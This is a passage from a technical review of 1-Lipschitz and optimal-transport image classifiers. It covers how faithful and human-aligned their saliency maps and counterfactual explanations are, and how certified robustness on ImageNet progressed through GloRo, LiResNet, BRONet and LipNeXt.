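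The step $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$ also fails to reach the boundary. At $(1,0)$ the rescaled score, and therefore the certified radius, is 0.02, but the nearest boundary point is about 0.5 away, almost straight to the left. The step moves 0.02 nearly straight down, to a point where the score is still more than half its original value.

Orthogonal layers would not prevent this. They make the gradient's length 1 almost everywhere, but the score $0.02\,x_1$ plus a zigzag in $x_2$ with slopes of ±0.9998 also meets that condition. If the zigzag stays within ±0.01, that score also classifies every point correctly.

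The hKR loss does distinguish these functions. The average score on the correct side is 1 for $x_1$ and only 0.02 for $g/50.01$, so the Wasserstein term strongly favours $x_1$. Every optimal score equals $x_1$ plus a constant in the region between the two lines. Such a score must differ by exactly 2 between partners, and moving one partner sideways by a small $d$ lengthens the distance between them by only about $d^2/4$. If the score also varied with $x_2$, it would therefore differ by more than the distance for some slightly diagonal pair, which the 1-Lipschitz constraint forbids.

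The constant can have any magnitude up to $1-m$. The direction of the gradient is therefore determined, but the boundary need not lie midway between the classes.

Without a Wasserstein term, the result of training with a hinge loss depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.005, the loss is zero for both $x_1$ and $g/50.01$, so training would not move the network away from $g/50.01$. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero only for scores that equal $x_1$ between the lines. In this example, then, the gradient improves because the loss rewards large scores, and adding a Wasserstein term is one way to reward them.

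### From adversarial example to counterfactual explanation

A *counterfactual explanation* answers the question "why A and not B?" by showing what would have to be different for the answer to be B. An adversarial example formally does this too, but for an ordinary network the change looks like noise and explains little to a person.

Serrurier and colleagues argue that the boundary step of an OTNN counts as an explanation because it follows the transport path from one class to the other. They build on earlier proposals to use transport plans as counterfactuals. In one of these, de Lara and others argue that the partner an optimal plan assigns to an input can coincide with the counterfactual from a causal model, when one is available. The plan minimises the average change over all pairs, so moving to the partner isn't the smallest change for an individual picture. The saliency map shows how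 much each pixel has to change on the way to the other class.

At an exact optimum, the gradient is $(x-z)/\|x-z\|_2$, so the saliency map is the rescaled absolute difference between the images $x$ and $z$. The boundary point lies on the segment between them, so it looks like a double exposure. If a smiling face is paired with another person in front of a different wall, the map highlights the wall as well as the mouth. It highlights mainly the mouth only if the plan pairs the face with one that is nearly identical apart from the smile.

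This depends on how the classes differ overall. In the plane example, $x_2$ had the same spread in both classes. Suppose instead that it is 1.5 higher on average in the class at $x_1 = 1$, ranging from −0.25 to 1.75 there and from −1.75 to 0.25 in the other class. Now the optimal plan can move every point by $(-2, -1.5)$, a distance of 2.5, and the optimal score is

$$f = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2.$$

It classifies every point correctly with a score of at least 0.65, so for any margin up to 0.65 it minimises the hKR loss whatever the hinge weight. Its gradient is $(0.8, 0.6)$, although $x_1$ alone separates the classes perfectly. If $x_1$ stood for wearing a hat and $x_2$ for a bright background, the explanation would be "remove the hat and darken the background". This is faithful, because the score does depend on the background. But darkening the background has nothing to do with taking off a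 hat, and the loss contains no information about that.

Another limit is that the transport plan is based on pixel-by-pixel distance. A picture of a cat shifted a few pixels to the left can count as very different from the original, while a dog against a similar background may count as close. The changes that minimise total pixel distance therefore need not correspond to changes in meaning or cause. Serrurier, Béthune and colleagues list the restriction to Euclidean transport among their method's limitations in the slides *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints*, and leave open how to handle other norms.

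### Exact optima and finite data

The proof requires $f$ to be differentiable at the picture. This is a mild condition for classes that are spread out smoothly, because a 1-Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. But a training set is finite, so the condition can fail at every training point. In the plane example, we can clip the function $x_1$ to the interval $[-1, 1]$ without changing any training score. The clipped function is still optimal, but it has a corner at each training point and therefore no gradient there.

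Split mass causes the same problem. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) shows that if the plan sends mass from one point to two partners in different directions, no optimal score is differentiable at that point. In the paper's simplest example, one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 and 1, so the optimal score is $1 - |x|$, which has a corner at 0. For real datasets, Serrurier and colleagues define the partner as the point that receives the most mass, but the optimal score still has no gradient at a point whose mass is split in different directions.

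Petzka and colleagues also stress that the slope of 1 is guaranteed only on segments between partners. In many dimensions, most points lie on no such segment. A test picture, for example, has no partner in a plan computed from the training set. If $f$ is optimal only for the training set, the theory guarantees only that its gradient at a new picture has length at most 1. The result covers new pictures if $f$ is optimal for the complete distributions of both classes, but nobody can compute that function.

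Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trained networks come close to the right gradient. Korotin and colleagues built test cases with known answers. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function made of cones, drew random points and moved each one down the function's steepest line. This makes the chosen function optimal by construction, so its gradient is the correct answer. They tested many of the methods used in image generators, including networks with GroupSort and orthonormal weights, on distributions as complex as 64 × 64 pictures of faces. In high dimensions, none of the methods computed the Wasserstein distance accurately, but many approximated the gradient meaningfully. This is encouraging for saliency maps, which need only the gradient, although none of these networks used the hKR loss.

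The 2021 experiments on detecting eyeglasses give indirect evidence that one step along the gradient is close to the best possible attack on an hKR network. If it were the best, more elaborate attacks would do no better. For perturbations of norm 2, Serrurier and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.4% under a single gradient step and 88.6% under Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, so the single step was at least as effective. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 90.5% under the single step and 32.1% under the stronger attack. At norm 5, however, the stronger attack lowered the hKR network's accuracy further than the single step did. The closed form is thus a good approximation near the picture but a worse one further away.

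The published counterfactual pictures depart further from the theory. They have the form $x - t f(x)\nabla f(x)$, where $t = 1$ should reach the boundary, but Serrurier and colleagues use $t = 10$ to open and close mouths and values from 5 to 20 to add moustaches. Some overshoot is legitimate, because the partner $z$ of $x$ lies beyond the boundary. At an exact optimum, $z$ is at $t = 1 + |f(z)|/|f(x)|$. If the two scores are equal in size, $t$ is 2 in both directions. If one direction requires $t = 10$, the reverse requires only about 1.1, so a value of 10 for both opening and closing mouths can't be typical of an optimal plan. Either the network's scores are much smaller than the true distances, or the pictures exaggerate the change to make it visible.

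### More than two classes

Both propositions concern a single score that separates two classes. The original multiclass version of the loss trains one score per class, using a separate hKR loss to compare that class with all the others. The transport argument still applies to each score, but for a class such as cats, it pairs cats with a mixture of everything else. The gradient of the cat score therefore helps explain why an input is classified as a cat rather than something else, whereas a counterfactual explanation usually involves a specific alternative class.

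This version works poorly with many classes, partly because the one correct class carries little weight against all the wrong ones. Serrurier and colleagues therefore changed the loss to weight each picture's wrong classes by a *softmax*, which gives more weight to higher scores and makes the weights add up to 1 however many classes there are. On Fashion-MNIST this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.6%, about the same as an unconstrained network, but made the network somewhat less robust.

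It also means that neither proposition covers the loss. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality concerns a difference between two averages with fixed weights, but here the weights depend on the scores the network is learning. The ImageNet network's softmax is so sharp that a wrong class scoring 0.02 higher than another gets about 55 times its weight, so training mostly compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. The hinge term also has a weight of 500. The theory can therefore at most suggest why the ImageNet network's gradients might be meaningful.

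The counterfactuals are least convincing on ImageNet, where Serrurier and colleagues report that the network produces no significant counterfactual explanations. They suggest that the cause may be the difficulty of defining a transport plan for each pair of the 1,000 classes.

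## 2022 to 2026: how good are the explanations, and what do they show?

The transport theory describes exact optima, which training never reaches, so researchers have to measure how good the explanations of trained networks are. 1-Lipschitz networks do better than ordinary ones on most of these measurements. Their saliency maps vary less, predict the effect of removing parts of a picture somewhat better, and overlap more with the regions people pick out. But the experiments changed several parts of the network at once, so they don't show which change helped. A map that matches people's choices may also fail to reflect what the network used.

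### Explanations that survive retraining

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested whether a network's explanation of a picture depends on having seen that picture in training. They split the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four parts, so that every picture was new to exactly one network. They compared that network's explanation map of the picture with the maps from the other four. They defined the distance between two maps as 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation, which measures how similarly the maps order the pixels by importance.

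They derived two scores from these distances. *Mean generalisability* is 1/(1 + average distance), taken over cases where both networks classify the picture correctly. *Relative consistency* (ReCo) also uses the cases where only one network is correct. Networks that disagree about a picture should have different explanations, so their maps should be further apart. ReCo is 1 if a threshold on the distance perfectly separates the cases where one network is correct from those where both are, and 0 if no threshold separates them at all.

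On CIFAR-10, plain saliency maps had a ReCo of 0.81 for 1-Lipschitz networks and 0.15 for ResNet-18. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture, had 0.90 against 0.15. RISE was also better on the 1-Lipschitz networks, with 0.84 against 0.52. It hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the network's score, without using gradients, so cleaner gradients don't fully explain the advantage. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, had about the same ReCo on both, and its variant Grad-CAM++ was worse on the 1-Lipschitz networks, with 0.24 against 0.49.

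All the networks had an accuracy of 78%, give or take 4 points, which rules out differences in accuracy as an explanation for the results. But the ordinary networks were well below their usual accuracy: the ResNet-18 of Ganz and colleagues reached 93.6% on the same dataset. Serrurier and colleagues point out that the 1-Lipschitz networks were not OTNNs. If so, some of the benefit does not depend on the transport loss.

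### Fidelity and stability of OTNN saliency maps

Serrurier and colleagues studied OTNNs on four datasets: Fashion-MNIST, ImageNet, photographs of cats and dogs, and CelebA, a collection of faces with labels such as "moustache". For ImageNet and the cat and dog photographs, they built a 1-Lipschitz version of ResNet-50.

Their main measure, *μFidelity*, shows how well a map predicts what happens when parts of the picture disappear. One divides the picture into a grid (9 × 9 on ImageNet), picks random cells that cover 20% of it, replaces them with zeros or random noise, and records how far the class score falls. After many repetitions, one correlates the falls with the total saliency of the replaced cells:

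$$\mu\text{Fidelity} = \operatorname{corr}_u\Big(\sum_{i \in u} g_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_{u \to \text{baseline}})\Big).$$

Here $u$ is the set of replaced pixels and $g_i(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $i$. A perfect map would score 1. *Stability* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after a small random change to the picture, averaged over such changes, so lower is better.

The table gives the results for plain saliency maps, with the OTNN first and the unconstrained network second. The CelebA figures are for the moustache label.

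| Dataset | Fidelity, noise | Fidelity, zeros | Stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The OTNN did better in all twelve comparisons. On every dataset, its plain saliency map also had higher fidelity than any of the five explanation methods achieved on the unconstrained network.

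The results are modest in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.240 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how far the score falls. A stability of 0.60 means the maps of a picture and a slightly altered copy have an average rank correlation of only 0.40. This low correlation is compatible with the constraint, which limits the gradient's length but not how quickly its direction changes.

Serrurier and colleagues also conclude that on OTNNs the plain saliency map is as good as more elaborate methods, which would save a lot of computation. The evidence for this is mixed. On CelebA, the average distance between the saliency and SmoothGrad maps was 0.00031 for the OTNN and 0.14 for the unconstrained network, but on ImageNet the two distances were nearly the same. The fidelity on ImageNet was 0.240 for saliency and 0.001 for SmoothGrad, and two nearly identical maps could not score so differently.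 (By the definitions in the paper's appendix, saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient and SmoothGrad doesn't, which may be part of the reason.)

Other methods sometimes did better than plain saliency. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank picture to the real one. With zeros as the replacement, its fidelity on the Fashion-MNIST OTNN was 0.543, more than twice that of saliency. The *insertion* test restores pixels to a blank picture in order of importance, and a good map makes the score rise quickly. In this test on CelebA, saliency came last of six methods for both networks.

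None of these tests includes an adversarially trained network, but Serrurier and colleagues compared one with an OTNN and a standard network on the dataset of Shah and colleagues, in which each picture contains a digit and a meaningless pattern. Among the 20% of pixels with the largest gradients, 47.5% lay in the half of the picture with the pattern for the standard network, 16.8% for the OTNN and 16.7% for the adversarially trained network. Among the top 30%, the figures were 48.4%, 32.9% and 29.9%. The OTNN was therefore no better than adversarial training on this dataset at those settings, and either kind of robustness may be enough to get the benefit.

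### Accuracy, and how little margin the ImageNet network needs

On ImageNet, the OTNN is 67% accurate, compared with 75% for the unconstrained ResNet-50. A larger OTNN, with about 50 million parameters instead of 25 million, reaches 70%. On cats and dogs, the OTNN reaches 96% and the unconstrained network 98%. OTNNs take 3 to 6 times as long to train as unconstrained networks, but take about the same time to make predictions.

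Serrurier and colleagues describe the results on CelebA as comparable too, which is too favourable to the OTNN. Averaged over 22 labels, the OTNN correctly classified about 82% of the faces that had the feature and 81% of those that didn't, compared with 76% and 94% for the unconstrained network. The OTNN detected 86% of moustaches but also reported one on 24% of the faces without. Since only about 4% of the faces have a moustache, roughly seven in eight of these detections are false alarms. The fidelity of 0.244 was therefore measured on explanations of a poor detector.

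The accuracy of 67% on ImageNet also says nothing about certificates, because Serrurier and colleagues report no certified accuracy for this network. Their settings suggest that the certified radii may be tiny. The hinge margin was 0.05, so the hinge penalty for a picture disappears once the correct class scores at least 0.05 and every wrong class at most −0.05. That is a gap of 0.1, which certifies a radius of

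$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.07.$$

How small a radius of 0.07 is depends on the pixel scale. According to the appendix, the ImageNet pictures went through the standard ResNet preprocessing, without rescaling to between 0 and 1. In TensorFlow, which supplied the unconstrained network, this normally means subtracting an average colour from values that run from 0 to 255. The usual test distance of 36/255 then becomes 36, and the radius is about one five-hundredth of it. Another common kind of preprocessing divides each colour by its standard deviation, which would make the radius about a ninth of the test distance. The first reading seems more likely, because the cat-and-dog network used the same preprocessing with a margin of 18. That is half the test distance on the 0-to-255 scale, but would be an implausible 28 times the test distance on the other.

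This is inferred from the loss, and the network's actual margins could be larger, since the Wasserstein term still favours wider gaps. But with a hinge weight of 500, a score short of the margin affects training about 500 times as strongly as one beyond it. Such settings favour accuracy over large certificates, so the 67% is not directly comparable with the accuracy of networks trained for certificates at 36/255.

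The cat-and-dog network had to reach a margin 360 times as large as the ImageNet network's, yet the fidelity of its saliency maps improved much less. The datasets differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that larger margins bring better explanations.

### Comparing saliency maps with people's choices

The best-known result about OTNNs concerns agreement with people. It uses data from *ClickMe*, an online game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas until the player's partner, the image classifier VGG16, recognises the object. Averaging over players gives a map of the probability that someone clicks each pixel. The maps therefore show what people chose to reveal to a neural network. The dataset covers 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

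Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, turned this into a score. For each picture, they computed the rank correlation between a network's saliency map and the human map. They then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players, so a score of 1 means a network's maps match the human maps as well as the two halves' maps match each other. They tested 84 networks, 13 of them trained for robustness to noise or adversarial examples. The highest score was 0.38, for DenseNet121. Among the more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose.

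They also trained *harmonized* networks, whose loss penalizes differences between the saliency map and the human map. Serrurier and colleagues used the same code to compare OTNNs with more than 100 networks, some of which appear in this table.

| Network | Human alignment | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large OTNN | 0.57 | 70.0 |
| OTNN | 0.54 | 67.0 |
| Harmonized ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 77.0 |
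| VGG16 | 0.35 | 71.3 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 74.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 76.0 |

Surprisingly, the OTNN scored higher than a network trained specifically to imitate the human maps. Its low accuracy doesn't explain this, because BagNet33, which had 63% accuracy, scored only 0.22. But Serrurier and colleagues overstate this result when they write that OTNNs agree with people more than any other tested model, because a harmonized vision transformer in the study by Fel, Felipe and colleagues scored 0.73. The OTNN's score of 0.54 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.36 before the division by 0.66, so its maps still differ a great deal from the human ones.

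The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored no higher than the ordinary one, which seems to show that robustness alone doesn't produce agreement. But its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower, which suggests that the adversarial training was mild. For comparison, a larger and strongly robust ResNet-101 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had a clean accuracy of 71.0%. A fairer test would compare an OTNN with an adversarially trained network of similar accuracy.

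### Which change made the difference?

The OTNN version of ResNet-50 has constrained weights and is trained with the hKR loss. It also uses MinMax instead of ReLU, centres the activations instead of applying full batch normalisation, and has different pooling layers. The unconstrained ImageNet network came pretrained with TensorFlow, so the training schedule differed too. When measuring explanations, Serrurier and colleagues never varied these factors one at a time. In particular, they did not train the same 1-Lipschitz network with cross-entropy, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the constraint.

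In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that much of the fine-grained noise in ordinary gradients comes from max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region. The noise rose sharply at every max-pooling layer of a ResNet-50, even before training, and was much weaker after they switched to average pooling. Strided convolutions, which skip pixels, also contribute to the noise. Filtering the noise out of the gradient, with a cut-off tuned for each architecture, improved the faithfulness scores of every gradient-based method they tried.

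The 1-Lipschitz ResNet has no max-pooling, which could explain part of its advantage on ImageNet. The same may be true on ClickMe, because the human maps are smooth and pixel noise lowers a network's correlation with them whatever features it uses. But max-pooling can't explain all of the OTNNs' advantage, because they also did better on CelebA, where the unconstrained network used average pooling, and on Fashion-MNIST, where both networks reduced the picture with strided convolutions.

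Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They kept the architecture, size and data fixed and varied only the balance between two objectives, classifying pictures and modelling which pictures are likely. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest when the weight on modelling was about 0.3, and lower at both extremes. Since the objective alone can change the score, the hKR loss could plausibly do so too, but nobody appears to have tested it this way.

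The transport theory only weakly supports the claim that the loss explains the ClickMe result. That result comes from the ImageNet network, which uses a multiclass loss that the propositions don't cover. Serrurier and colleagues also admit that this network's counterfactual pictures aren't convincing. If following the gradient doesn't visibly change an image from one class to another, the gradient's agreement with human maps probably has some other cause.

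### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

A faithful explanation shows what the model used, even if that looks absurd. Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and get a low ClickMe score, because people click on the ship.

People tend to click near the middle of a picture, so Fel, Felipe and colleagues included a control: they averaged many human maps and used the result as the "explanation" of every picture. This fixed map agreed with people more closely than half of the 84 networks did, although it contains no information about any network. It would also be perfectly stable, since it never changes. The OTNN scored well above this control, so it did more than highlight the centre. Still, the control shows that neither agreement nor stability is evidence of faithfulness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta,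 Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents its stability index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

Adebayo and colleagues had made a related point in 2018 with their *sanity checks*. They randomised a network's weights, or trained it on shuffled labels, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that some methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels. A map that stays the same after such changes can't be explaining what the network learned, however sensible it looks.

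An explanation can be faithful to a bad network. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues damaged ImageNet networks by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or giving wrong labels to up to 30% of the training pictures. Generalisability and consistency fell as the damage increased, but μFidelity stayed about the same.

In every network, the plain gradient exactly describes the effect of infinitely small changes to the input, so an ordinary network's noisy gradient map accurately reflects its noisy sensitivity. μFidelity tests whether the same map also predicts the effect of a very large change, the loss of a fifth of the picture. OTNNs did better on this measure, which is the strongest evidence that their explanations are more faithful.

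The size of that advantage depends on the test. On ImageNet, the OTNN's saliency fidelity was 60 times the unconstrained network's when noise replaced the missing cells, but only 3 times when zeros did. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey many such conflicts between evaluations and recommend that researchers always report what replaces a missing feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which a faithfulness test counts only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input the test uses. A test on photographs with a fifth of their area replaced by noise would not normally qualify. μFidelity may therefore partly measure a network's ability to handle unfamiliar images, which a Lipschitz constraint could well improve.

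The stability scores raise a similar problem. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual measures confuse the robustness of an explanation method with that of the model it explains. This matters less here, because the aim is to find models that are easier to explain. But Serrurier and colleagues averaged over random changes, while an attacker could look for the change that alters the map most. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) measures this worst case.

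Serrurier and colleagues also infer from the ClickMe result that OTNNs rely less on spurious correlations. The score can't show this, because two observers can look at the same region and use it differently. Fel, Felipe and colleagues tested how observers use these regions separately. They showed partly hidden pictures to 199 people and to networks, and compared how accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. The published OTNN results include no such test.

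Another stricter test uses pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, four adversarially trained networks predicted people's choices on such pictures only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time. None of the four networks was an OTNN, so how one would do is unknown.

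As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the OTNN measurements on ImageNet. Fel restates the earlier finding that 1-Lipschitz networks give more stable explanations, but is a co-author of both that study and the OTNN paper.

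## 2021 to 2026: scaling to ImageNet, and the accuracy that is still lost

Serrurier and colleagues published clean but not certified accuracies for their ImageNet networks. Nobody reported a deterministic certified accuracy for ImageNet until 2023. Since then, the best CRA at 36/255 has risen from 35.0% to 41.2%, and the clean accuracy of the same networks has risen from 45.6% to 57.0%, compared with about 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Different researchers attribute the remaining gap to network size, the amount of training data or the architecture.

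### An extra class for uncertified pictures

The first networks to scale to ImageNet are not strictly 1-Lipschitz. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduces *GloRo* networks, which have unconstrained weights. Training computes a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant at every step and relies on the loss to keep that bound small.

A GloRo network has one artificial class, written ⊥, besides the real ones. If class $j$ has the highest score, the score of ⊥ is

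$$f_\perp(x) = \max_{i\neq j}\,\{f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\},$$

where $K_{ji}$ bounds how fast the gap between the scores of $j$ and $i$ can change. The added term $\varepsilon K_{ji}$ is the most that rival $i$ can gain on $j$ when an attacker moves the picture by $\varepsilon$. If $f_j$ is still higher than $f_\perp$, the prediction is certified at $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥, meaning "not certified".

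Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, and $K_{ji} = \sqrt2$ for every pair. At $\varepsilon = 36/255$ the added term is 0.2, so ⊥ scores 0.9 and the first class has the highest score. At 72/255 the added term is 0.4, so ⊥ has the highest score, 1.1.

The network computes $K_{ji}$ by multiplying the norms of all layers before the last, estimated by power iteration, by $\|w_j - w_i\|_2$, where $w_j$ and $w_i$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Training can use ordinary cross-entropy. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, the loss penalises both wrong predictions and correct ones that aren't certified. The gradient also passes through $K_{ji}$, so training reduces any steepness that doesn't help classification.

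Leino and colleagues proved that a global Lipschitz constant can, in principle, certify as much as the local constants that Hein and Andriushchenko had preferred. If a classifier certifies a finite set of pictures at radius $\varepsilon$ using its local constants, another classifier can certify the same pictures, with the same labels and radius, using its global constant. Certified pictures with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the point midway between them would need both labels. As Huster and colleagues had shown, some 1-Lipschitz score can then certify all of them at $\varepsilon$, though the proof doesn't show that training will find such a score.

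### More layers and more classes

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) applied the GloRo method to ImageNet in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. They first had to make deeper networks work. An ordinary residual block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$, and if $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the usual bound for the block is $1 + K_g$. This bound is exact only if the correction points in the same direction as the input when the block stretches that input the most. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. If a linear correction is half as long as the input and perpendicular to it, the block stretches distances by $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, but the bound is 1.5. Over 12 such blocks, the product of the true constants is 3.8 and the product of the bounds is 130.

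*LiResNet* uses a linear correction, $x + \mathrm{Conv}(x)$, so the whole block is one linear map and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. A MinMax after each block adds the nonlinearity. The block can represent only what a plain convolution can, but the skip connection makes a deep stack easier to train. On CIFAR-10, a plain convolutional network had a CRA of 64.0% with 6 blocks and 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18. An ordinary residual network stayed at about 60% across depths. LiResNet improved from 65.5% to 66.6% with depth, though the gains stopped at about 30 blocks.

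The number of classes was the other obstacle. The GloRo loss acts mainly on the strongest rival, and on Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, that rival kept changing. Early in training it differed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the pictures, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Progress against one rival could be lost while training dealt with another. The *EMMA* loss (efficient margin maximisation) works against all rivals at once:

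$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_i \exp\left(f_i(x) + \tilde\varepsilon_i K_{yi}\right)}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the certified radius against rival $i$, $(f_y - f_i)/K_{yi}$, clipped to $[0, \varepsilon]$. If the rival scores higher than the correct class, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is 0 and its term is the same as in ordinary cross-entropy, so training corrects the mistake first. If the correct class scores higher, but by too little to be certified at $\varepsilon$, the loss treats the two as tied. Once the picture is certified at $\varepsilon$ against that rival, the term shrinks as the margin grows.

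The gain from EMMA increased with the number of classes. EMMA raised LiResNet's certified robust accuracy (CRA) by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and more than 1 on Tiny ImageNet.

On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and a CRA of 35.0% at 36/255. Several kinds of orthogonal convolution did not easily fit into memory at this image size. Having many classes still hurt robust networks much more than ordinary ones. At radius 1, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, but lowered both the clean and the certified accuracy of the robust network by about 30%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a robust classifier needs a gap of $2\varepsilon$ between every pair of classes. They add that some ImageNet labels are wrong and that many photographs show several objects, which makes a single robust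 label questionable.

Later that year, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) added eight large orthogonal dense layers to the end of LiResNet and trained it on generated images as well as real ones. This raised the ImageNet figures to 49.0% and 38.3%.

### Reflections, and a loss that fades

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, returned to exactly orthogonal convolutions. Their network, *BRONet*, computes each weight matrix from a free matrix $V$ that has fewer columns than rows:

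$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$, so $W$ is a reflection that reverses the part of its input in this space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since $P^2 = P$, we have $W^2 = I - 4P + 4P = I$, and $W$ is symmetric, so it is orthogonal. For example, if $V$ is the single column $(1,1)^\top$, $W$ maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, -x_1)$.

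This requires inverting one small matrix and no iteration, whereas SOC and LOT both stop an infinite process after finitely many steps. $V$ must have fewer columns than rows, because if it were square, $P$ would be the identity and $W$ would always be $-I$. Some transformations, such as a rotation by 30 degrees, require two reflections in succession. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula to the matrix at each frequency, as Cayley layers do.

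The *logit annealing* loss starts from the cross-entropy with an offset described in the section on loss functions. Let $p$ be the resulting softmax probability of the correct class. The loss is

$$-T\,(1-p)^\beta \log p,$$

where $T$ is a temperature that divides the scores. The factor $(1-p)^\beta$ fades out pictures that already have a comfortable margin. With $\beta = 2$, it is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. An earlier loss had rewarded extra margin on every correctly classified picture, however large the margin already was. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't enlarge all its margins indefinitely, so training should spend its effort on pictures that still need it. On CIFAR-100, their loss gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.275 for the earlier loss and 0.258 for cross-entropy.

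They also measured how much each change contributed on ImageNet without generated pictures. They started from a LiResNet with a CRA of 35.3% at 36/255. The new loss added 1.3 percentage points, a different pooling layer 0.5 and the reflections another 0.5, bringing the CRA to 37.6%.

### LipNeXt: training along the orthogonal matrices

In January 2026 Hu and colleagues presented LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet on ImageNet. LipNeXt uses neither convolution nor a map that produces orthogonal matrices, the two computationally heavy parts of earlier designs.

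An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights $X$, which generally destroys their orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies by a small rotation instead. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$, the basic step is

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(A), \qquad A = -\tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(X^\top G - G^\top X\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. $A$ is skew-symmetric, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal, and so is its product with $X$. (The actual optimiser also uses momentum and rescales its steps, as the standard optimiser Adam does.)

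SOC also uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, but to produce the entire layer, which takes many terms of the series. LipNeXt uses it only to compute each training step. When the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the term $A^2/2$. The truncated series can then lengthen a vector by at most about two parts in ten million.

Over 10,000 steps, errors of this size could accumulate to 0.2% in the worst case. LipNeXt therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. Without this correction, the CRA on CIFAR-10 was 72.3% instead of 73.2%.

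Many optimisers also stabilise training by regularly averaging the current weights with earlier ones, but the average of orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal. For example, averaging a quarter-turn left and a quarter-turn right gives the zero matrix. LipNeXt instead goes back to the earlier weights and applies half the rotation accumulated since then.

### A shift instead of a convolution

These updates work for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes channels and moves information between pixels in separate operations. One block computes

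$$Z = \sigma\left(M R^\top\, \mathcal{S}(R(X + p)) + b\right).$$

The orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the channels at each pixel. The shift $\mathcal{S}$ then moves one sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, and the same number down, left and right, while the remaining three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. $R^\top$ undoes the first mixing, and a second orthogonal matrix $M$ mixes the channels again. The activation function $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. (Taking the absolute value of half of them, with a suitable rotation before and after, gives exactly MinMax.)

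The term $p$ is a learned number for each pixel. Without it, the blocks would treat every position alike, because the shifts wrap around and the grid therefore has no edges. Each block moves information by one pixel, so 32 blocks are enough to carry it across the network's 16 × 16 grid.

On CIFAR-10, the CRA was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted, and 53.6% with none shifted.

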